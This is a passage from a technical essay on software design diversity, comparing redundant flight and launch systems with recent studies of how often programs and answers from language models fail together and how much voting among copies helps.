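*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the airliner's computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. Boeing used different kinds of processor, as Airbus did, but decided against different versions of the software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, who cite Yeh, Boeing decided this because diversity would have required it to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers.

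Communication between programmers and engineers helps to catch errors in the requirements. A programmer who finds a requirement strange can ask the engineer responsible for it and may learn that it is wrong. If several teams must stay separate, these questions must go through a coordinator, and Bishop notes that coordinators can become overloaded. In NASA's experiment with 20 versions, each team asked an average of 150 questions.

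The Project on Diverse Software gives some support to both companies. In this experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. Every fault the researchers found when they compared the finished programs came from something missing or ambiguous in the requirements, which supports Boeing's emphasis on requirements. But the teams had interpreted the unclear passages differently, so five of the seven faults each occurred in only one program, and a vote could have masked them.

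Separate teams offer much less protection if a requirement is clear but wrong. The Ariane board wanted closer cooperation between the project's partners, and outside experts to review the specifications and code. Rules that keep teams apart make such cooperation harder. Giving each language-model worker only part of the information has a similar drawback.

Suppose, as an invented example, that errors in the requirements and errors in the code each cause five failures in a million uses of a single program. Using three versions might reduce the coding failures by a factor of 19, as it did for Knight and Leveson's programs, leaving about 0.3. If keeping the teams apart doubled the failures from bad requirements, the total would rise from 10 to 10.3. If it added only one such failure, the total would fall to 6.3, and the extra versions would be well worth having. Neither Boeing nor Airbus has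 published figures that show which case is closer to its own.

### What service records can and cannot show

Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that several safety-critical systems with diverse software were in service, and that nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by design faults in that software. They thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had helped, but they could not tell how much. If each version is very reliable, a system may run for years without an accident whether or not it has a second version.

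Records of disagreements between versions are also hard to interpret. A disagreement may mean that one version had a design fault and the other prevented an accident. It may also come from a temporary hardware fault, which identical software on a second computer could have handled, or from a harmless difference between two correct programs. Manufacturers have said they found some software faults, none of them threatening, but have published little data.

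The records cannot show whether manufacturers would have gained more reliability by spending the same money on testing a single version. Littlewood and colleagues still see a case for diversity as insurance against a single version turning out unusually bad, because software quality varies greatly from project to project. The civil aviation guidelines they describe allow a company to use diversity in place of some other safeguards, but only if the company demonstrates the benefit. Airbus did not rely on diversity to get its aircraft certified.

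Accident inquiries have a different bias, because they examine cases in which redundancy failed. The Ariane and NATS inquiries prove that identical units can fail on the same input and explain how, but they cannot show how often this happens. Lee and Iyer could estimate how often systems survived software failures because their reports also covered successful recoveries. Their estimate may be too low, because experienced Tandem engineers believed that customers did not report about 80% of software failures and that most of these halted only one processor. If so, the true survival rate could have been as high as 96%.

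A long record of success may also be weak evidence of how a system will behave in new conditions. The NATS software had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018, but NATS found that the failure required a combination of six conditions, which none of those plans had contained. Ariane 4 had flown with essentially the same inertial software as Ariane 5 but never had the same failure, because its trajectory kept the variable within range.

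## Programs written by language models

Cost has long kept N-version programming rare, and it was the main reason NATS gave for not using different software in its second system. Language models now write small programs so cheaply that anyone can have dozens of versions. In June and July 2026, three research groups published measurements of how often such versions fail together. One group repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students, another compared programs from one model with programs from several, and the third paired models' programs with programs written by people.

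### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to coding agents. A coding agent is a model together with a harness, the software that lets it edit files and run commands. The researchers used 23 models in five harnesses and asked each for a program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations. The agents received the same 15 sample inputs and comparison function as the students, but no hints about algorithms.

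Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, using the same definition of failure as in 1986. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. Knight and Leveson's formula predicts 115 such inputs if failures are independent, and 429 is 29.2 standard deviations above that.

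The observed 429 coincidences are less than four times the expected 115, compared with a tenfold excess in 1986. The ratio is this low largely because of the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about three quarters of the expected coincidences. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, about 14 times as many.

The failures followed a simple pattern. Ron and colleagues do not print the breakdown below, but it follows from their counts of failures, matching pairs and failing triples:

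| Programs | Inputs on which each one failed |
| --- | --- |
| 27 | none |
| 16 (4 in Pascal, 4 in Python, 8 in Rust) | the same 419 |
| 1 | those 419 and about 550 others |
| 1 | those 419 and about 10,050 others |
| 2 (1 in Pascal, 1 in Python) | the same 10 |
| 1 | about 435, none shared with another program |

There were 419 coincident failures among the programs in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, because at least four programs in each language failed on these inputs.

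The expected number shrinks quickly when there are fewer programs to pair. It was 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal, so the excess ranged from 17 times in Python to 155 times in Pascal. These ratios are larger than the overall one mainly because they divide the same 419 inputs by a smaller expected number, so they do not show that sharing a language made the programs much more alike. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 63% of those in the same language failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those in different languages. The difference was similar for harnesses, with 65% for pairs that shared one and 55% for pairs that did not.

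### The wrong circle

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points, separated by given numbers of other points in the sequence, fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger.

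For example, suppose two points are 2 units apart and the third lies midway between them, 0.1 units off the line. A circle of radius 1 encloses all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2. The students in 1986 had also had trouble with points on or near a straight line.

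A short test can easily miss the mistake, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random ones. The mistake also produces identical wrong answers. Each condition is either true or false, so two programs that get the same one wrong must give the same value.

The circle test may not fully explain the failures. Condition 2 applies the same test to three consecutive points, yet the Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14. Ron and colleagues do not discuss this difference. One possible reason for it is that conditions 9 and 14 use points spaced further apart in the sequence, which leaves fewer eligible sets of three. Because a condition holds if any eligible set satisfies it, a mistake about one set is then more likely to change the result.

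They attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures in conditions 3 and 10, which involve angles. The specification leaves unclear whether a program should measure the angle inside or outside the three points. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function's rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. The students' cosine fault arose from the same function. But the circle condition seems clear enough, and the agents that got it wrong made a mistake in geometry.

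The blogger behind *Reliability via N-version programming?* later reran the released programs. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reports that 14 of them gave 421 wrong outputs each. The released set evidently differs slightly from the set in the paper, since it is larger and includes a model that the paper does not list. The harness Codex, whose programs never failed in the paper, produced one of the 14. The blogger also ran two of the 14 programs on five other sets of random inputs, and in four of those sets the two programs' failure counts differed by one or two. Their mistakes were therefore very similar but not identical, a difference that a single run of a million inputs had not shown.

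### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this clear evidence for N-version programming with coding agents.

Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the 419 shared inputs. Any triple with at least two of those 18 also fails on all 419, and 5,406 triples (31%) do. These inputs account for an average of 157 failures per single program and 131 per triple, so voting removed only a sixth of them. Voting removed nearly all of the other 230 failures in the single-program average, but about 209 of those came from the worst program. Discarding that program would have given most of the benefit without any voting.

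In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty θ of the 419 inputs was 18/48, or 0.375. Because this is below 0.5, voting among more programs would keep reducing failures, but slowly. A vote among five programs would still fail on about 111 of these inputs on average.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
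| Expected for a vote of three under independence | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Largest share of programs wrong on one input | 30% | 38% |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but less reliable when they voted in groups of three. Voting made the students' programs 19 times more reliable and the agents' only three times. The comparison is rough because the two experiments drew their random inputs differently, and another batch from the same agents might contain more or fewer programs with the circle mistake. Each combination of harness, model and language produced only one program, so the experiment cannot show how often several programs from one model fail together.

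### Several programs from one model

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). They used three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, one that told the model to reason step by step, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. For each problem, every model wrote five programs per combination of language and prompt, for a total of 75.

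As in the 1986 experiment, the programs first had to pass a short test. This one had three basic cases, and about 41% of the programs failed it. The later tests for each problem consisted of ten ordinary inputs and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed. Another 40% of the programs passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the short test but failed at least one later test.

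The researchers then took majority votes among three or five programs for the same problem. They called a vote correct only if it passed every test, and measured its benefit by redundancy effectiveness, the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that voting in fact delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

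The reliability expected under independence was calculated by treating the share of tests each program failed as its probability of failing any one test. These shares were used to calculate the probability that a majority of the programs would pass one test, which was then raised to the power of the number of tests.

Suppose one program passes all 30 tests and two others fail three each. Only one of the three is fully correct, so their average reliability is one third. Under independence, the two faulty programs fail the same test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the vote passes all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. If half of such groups in fact vote correctly, their redundancy effectiveness is (0.5 − 0.33)/(0.74 − 0.33), or about 0.41.

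Across all groups, effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. The table shows how it changed when the members of a group shared a model, language or prompt:

| Members of the group | Three programs | Five programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
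| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A vote among three programs from one model achieved about a quarter of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and a vote among five did no better. All 12 models did better when grouped with other models than with more of their own programs, but groups of different models still achieved less than half of the possible gain.

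The 0.27 figure is probably optimistic for identical copies of a model working on one prompt. The programs in a same-model group could differ in language and prompt, and two programs picked at random from a model's 75 have only about a 5% chance of sharing both. Programs that shared both would probably have failed together at least as often.

Voting raised average reliability only slightly in absolute terms, from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the filter's results, since only 68% of the programs that passed it were fully correct. Nogueira and colleagues averaged over problems rather than programs, which may explain part of the difference.

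### Why same-model groups looked more reliable

Groups from a single model had higher absolute reliability than mixed groups, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for groups of three programs and 0.94 compared with 0.91 for groups of five. This difference comes from the way the filter selects programs and does not contradict the figures for effectiveness. Strong models have more programs left after the filter, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. If a strong model has 60 programs left for a problem and a weak one has 30, the strong model can form 34,220 groups of three and the weak one only 4,060. The average for same-model groups therefore mostly reflects strong models.

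Absolute reliability still matters to a designer who can choose the best model, because no combination that Nogueira and colleagues tested was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 alone, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. When three programs from two models vote, two from the weaker model can outvote one from the stronger.

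GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were the least correlated pair and had the highest effectiveness, 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. Voting among five programs from a pair of weak models gave slightly worse results than the average program in the group. Designers who want to mix models would benefit from first measuring how often they fail together.

### Hard tests and edge cases

The calculation for independent programs assumes that every test is equally hard, so that a program's failures fall at random among the tests. Real tests differ in difficulty, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone makes separately written programs fail together. A redundancy effectiveness below 1 may therefore mean only that some tests are hard for every program, and it does not prove that the programs share a particular mistake. The difference between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence of something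 specific to each model, because both kinds of group faced the same problems and tests.

Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary inputs and edge cases separately to reduce the effect of difficulty. Two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would, on average, share F₁F₂/T failures by chance. The actual number exceeded this by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases.

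These scores exaggerate the difference between ordinary inputs and edge cases, because the maximum score rises with the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten ordinary inputs and about 4.5 for 21 edge cases. Dividing by these maximums gives ordinary correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so the correlation is still higher on edge cases. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs is also wider on edge cases, at 0.78 in raw score compared with 0.36 on ordinary inputs, and it remains wider after the correction. A second copy of a model is therefore particularly poor at correcting the first copy's errors on edge cases.

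The researchers also read about 650 partly wrong programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, many programs counted step by step where a single calculation would do, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault. In another problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A vote can benefit from this variety, but the patterns could change with different inputs even though the programs would still have the same flaw.

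Nogueira and colleagues chose problems of medium difficulty, using earlier models' results to discard 824 of an initial 1,651 as too hard and 342 as too easy. The contest problems date from 2021 or earlier, so the models may have seen some solutions in training. Most of the 12 models were small or old, and none was among the strongest of 2026. A much better model would pass most of these tests, and the study cannot show how that model's few remaining failures would overlap.

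### Changing the language, prompt or temperature

The two studies suggest that asking one model for programs in several languages, or with several prompts, doesn't help much, though it is easier than finding a second good model. Using different languages raised effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44 on the contest problems, and using different kinds of prompt raised it by only 0.02 or 0.03. Even asking for an unconventional solution left the pattern of failures almost unchanged.

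Programs can look different and still fail alike. Nogueira and colleagues scored the similarity of code from 0 to 1. Python programs were the least similar, at 0.41, compared with 0.58 for C++. But their failures were the most similar of any language, so picking the versions that looked most different would have misled a designer.

The third study, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit from changing the programming language. It used three problems from the Online Judge, the contest site that had supplied van der Meulen's programs. Fourteen models wrote up to 24,800 programs for each problem in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and the researchers compared these with thousands written by people. They studied programs in pairs, counting a pair as failed only if both programs failed, and removed the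 worst programs step by step to see what happens as reliability improves.

For a problem called 3n+1, in pools where the average program fails on one input in 20,000, pairing programs that fail independently would reduce failures by a factor of 20,000. Pairing any two of the models' programs reduced failures by a factor of about 4,790. Pairing a C++ program with a Java program reduced them by a factor of 44,378, so these programs failed together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative covariance was possible.

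The result is fragile, though, because most programs in such a reliable pool are perfect and a few faulty ones determine the outcome. For example, only five of the 1,698 usable C++ programs from commercial models had any fault on this problem. Almeida and colleagues warn that when few faulty programs are left, a single kind of fault can inflate the gain.

Writing a program in another language should help with some mistakes more than others. Agents made the circle mistake, which concerns geometry, in all three languages. A program that fails because its local variables use too much memory may well avoid the problem in a language that handles memory differently. This would explain why the studies disagree, but none of them sorted its faults in a way that would test the explanation.

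Almeida and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On two of the three problems, pairing programs brought larger gains at higher temperatures, up to factors of 3.5 and 4.7. But on one of those two problems, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964 as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.5. On the third problem, the gain stayed near 1.15 at every temperature because most programs shared the same basic errors.

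### Pairing models with people

On all three problems, two of the models' programs failed together more often than independence predicts, and so did two of the people's. The table shows how many times less often a pair fails than a single program:

| Problem | One program fails once in | Two people's programs | Two models' programs | Expected under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3n+1 | 10,000 inputs | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
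| Factovisors | 100,000 inputs | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 100,000 inputs | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |

Pairing a program written by a person with one written by a model usually did better than either. The gain rose to 6,342 for 3n+1 and 407 for Factovisors, both still far below the 100,000 expected if the programs failed independently.

The reason seems to be that different inputs were hard for people and for models. The 3n+1 problem gives two numbers and asks for a property of the range between them. About 43% of the people's programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, while only 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did. Exactly 3,725 of the inputs have the larger number first, so many people probably assumed that the smaller would always come first. In Factors and Factorials, most of the people's programs worked well, but more than a fifth of the commercial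 models' programs failed on nearly every test, possibly because they did not print the answer in the required format.

These comparisons do not describe current teams very well. The people wrote their programs before language models were common. Many programmers now write code with a model's help, so their mistakes may overlap more with the models' mistakes. Three contest problems are also too few to show how often such pairs do well.

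### Agreement between programs

When there is no reference program, a developer can run several programs sampled from one model and check whether their outputs agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how well this detects errors. When only one output can be correct, two programs that disagree cannot both be right, so at least one is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most twice the probability of an error.

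Comparing several programs sampled from one model misses an error when all of them give the same wrong answer. In tests of 16 models on two sets of simple programming tasks, disagreement among ten samples revealed 69% of the tasks on which the model made errors in one set and 66% in the other. Taking 50 samples instead of ten increased detection by only eight percentage points.

Choosing an answer by agreement can do harm. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) points out that a shared error is especially likely to win when a task has several valid answers, because the votes for correct programs are then split among those answers.

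Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, call a related effect the "popularity trap". They had ten small models write ten repairs each for 525 bugs in real Java projects, then ran ten of the hundred repairs for each bug through the project's tests. Choosing the repairs whose code most resembled the others fixed only 25 bugs. Taking one repair from each model fixed 97, and choosing repairs that differed as much as possible fixed 164. The best single model fixed 112.

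The result for similar repairs is low partly because near-duplicates fill the ten places. All the figures depend on having tests that can identify a correct repair. With such tests, one good candidate is enough, whereas a majority vote requires more than one.

### Tests written by a second copy

A second copy of a model can also write tests for the first copy's program rather than write another version. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tried this in October with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, and tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

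The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults, while those of the fresh copy, which had the same weights, detected 95.4%. Most of the difference came from subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. A verifier from another company, GPT-5.5, detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's tests.

This result is compatible with the low effectiveness of same-model votes. Every program the builder wrote was correct, so the experiment could not test whether a second copy would catch a mistake that the model tends to make. The faults came from the researchers and from two other models. The result also does not show that a different model adds nothing, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests.

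## Repeated answers from the same model

Sion and April's experiment did not show whether a fresh copy of a model catches the mistakes that the model tends to make. Questions with short answers are easier to study because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, in a new context each time, and count how often the same wrong answer comes back.

### Where copies differ

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one token according to those probabilities. Two copies given the same text therefore start from the same probabilities and diverge only when their draws differ. An early difference can then grow, because each copy continues from its own text.

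Measurements in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* suggest that the important random choices in a sampled response come well before the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 198 multiple-choice questions 64 times each. In samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the letter the model chose was, at the median, over 700 million times as probable as the next most likely letter. The answer was practically certain by that point, so the randomness must have entered during the reasoning.

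Changing the context, such as by adding an instruction or reordering the options, changes the probabilities of a model's answers. But every copy still has the same weights, shaped by the same training data. If training gave the model a strong preference for one wrong answer, sampling again will usually produce that answer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer over 99% of the time. The questions came from a reading test and Bradley left out the passages, so the model often had to guess. For one question, it preferred the same option even when Bradley showed it only the list of answers.

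### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake of this kind a self-consistent error. They first recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then drew 15 random samples. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

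This definition is strict. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will give that answer only 21% of the time. Most such errors therefore count as inconsistent, even though a majority vote would almost never correct them.

Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Some of the larger models' self-consistent errors may be wrong answers that smaller models also gave, but less consistently. Either way, voting among repeated answers can correct a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

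They also tested ways of detecting errors. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Each figure is the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
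| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with a second model's activity added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Disagreement between samples cannot detect self-consistent errors, because the samples of such an error agree by definition. Its score can even fall below 0.5, because samples sometimes disagree on questions the model gets right, which makes the repeated errors look more trustworthy than those correct answers. The other rows are more informative, because the definition does not force those methods to do worse.

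The last row shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's internal activity contributes to the score. They expected this to work because different models seldom make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Across four models and two sets of questions, the remedy raised scores on self-consistent errors from a range of 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

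Using a verifier from a different model family may matter less than using a better verifier. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions, adding a large Llama model raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88, and adding the largest Qwen model raised it to 0.87. The method also requires labelled examples and access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

### Where voting stops helping

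Self-consistency is the practice of sampling a model several times and returning the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early success in which a vote of 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The guide says that accuracy always rises with more samples, though slowly after about 40. Later measurements confirm that the gains run out early, but they do not support the claim that accuracy always rises.

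Bay and Yearick calculated where voting levels off for three older models:

| Model and problems | One sample | Vote | At least one sample right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

The last column uses 10,000 samples per problem for GSM8K and 256 for MATH-500, a set of harder problems. On MATH-500, the vote stopped improving at about 64 samples, although the samples included the right answer for nearly twice as many problems as the vote got right.

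The voting rule makes a large difference. The small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems. With very many samples, requiring a strict majority would therefore get about 20% right, which is worse than a single sample. Taking the most common answer gets 45% because the wrong answers often differ from one another.

On harder questions the wrong answers are less scattered. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* compares one sample with a vote among 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses. Voting can lower accuracy by at most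 10 percentage points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but it can raise accuracy by up to 60 points on one the model gets right 40% of the time if the wrong answers are split.

A system given the best number of samples for each question could score about 10 to 14 points higher than one using a single sample. Agreement among the samples does not indicate that number. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where they agreed least.

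Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why samples agree on wrong answers. They took 32 votes on each question from five open models in each of four runs. They used three of the runs to estimate how strongly each model preferred each answer, then simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared them with the remaining run. The simulation reproduced all of the agreement on wrong answers. A fixed preference on each question is therefore enough to explain this agreement, just as Eckhardt and Lee explained coincident failures by the difficulty of each input.

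For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the same method explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Those data came from many people using their own prompts, so differences between prompts may account for the rest.

Models that reason at length before answering are right more often, but their remaining errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. The probability that two wrong answers to a question match was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, usually by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on MATH-500, it rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that most samples got wrong, from 37% to 14%.

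The two effects roughly offset each other. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident samples more weight, across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for voting among copies. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

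MAKER uses a separate call to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt, so no prompt has to include the history of the game. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and does not reason at length.

For each move, the system keeps drawing samples until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that a sample is right with probability p and that all wrong samples give the same answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

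P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The puzzle is solved only if every move is right, so the chance of success is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. Suppose each sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Without voting, the model would make about a thousand mistakes. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used three, and MAKER made every move correctly. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer puzzle needs few extra votes per move.

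MAKER discards a response and draws another if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the experiment, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, both votes should have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle, but this happened much more often when the software accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting.

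Errors were therefore not independent even in this task. They had seemed independent in an earlier trial, in which the model attempted 10,000 random moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. Each attempt produced too few errors for the trial to reveal a handful of difficult moves among a million. Butler and Finelli had described the same problem in testing separately written programs.

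The formula assumes that p is above one half on every move. Suppose that on one move the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, only 2%. The model can then solve the whole puzzle no more often than that.

Meyerson and colleagues describe one move that needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses they print, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and made an illegal move. Two of these responses contained the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so the system counted them as different answers. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples.

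Several features of the puzzle made it suitable for this method. The prompt supplied a strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each move had one right answer, which the software could compare exactly. The moves were all similar, and the error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. They also knew the right moves in advance, so they could measure error rates and choose a model before starting.

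The result still shows that a small model can have almost no fixed errors on a task, even over a million different inputs. It is less clear how many other tasks divide into steps like these. In a preliminary test, GPT-4.1-mini itself divided multiplication problems into parts and voted at each stage. It got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a single right answer that is easy to compare, unlike most plans or pieces of writing.

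### Variable and fixed errors in current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent the newest models are on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The test has 136 families of four similar questions. It includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than they would be in everyday use.

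Each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they had an 86% chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

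The published scores also show how often four tries at one question give the same result:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four | Mixed | Wrong on all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

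When a model answers the same question correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, its errors are variable, and another try might correct them. For 17 of the 18 models tested, if one try was wrong, the chance that three more would all be wrong was between about 50% and 70%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, that chance was over 90%. Even a perfect judge picking the best of four tries would raise that model's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

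Extra reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's variable errors but left the number of fixed ones about the same. The share of questions it got right on all four tries rose from 90.7% with little reasoning to 97.5% with a lot. The share it got right at least once was 97.9% in both cases.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, the share of families it got entirely right rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Mistakes in following a procedure therefore seem mostly to vary between attempts, while mistakes in perception are harder to remove by trying again or thinking longer.

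### Rewording, reordering and roles

Many of the fixed errors were limited to one question in a family of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question, and the model got the other three right on every try. Models got all four questions in a family right only 2 to 8 percentage points more often than they would have if errors on the four were independent.

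Data diversity can avoid narrow faults of this kind, but Kelly and colleagues changed their questions in ways that sometimes altered the right answer. To use such changes in a vote, a designer would need versions of the question whose answers also apply to the original.

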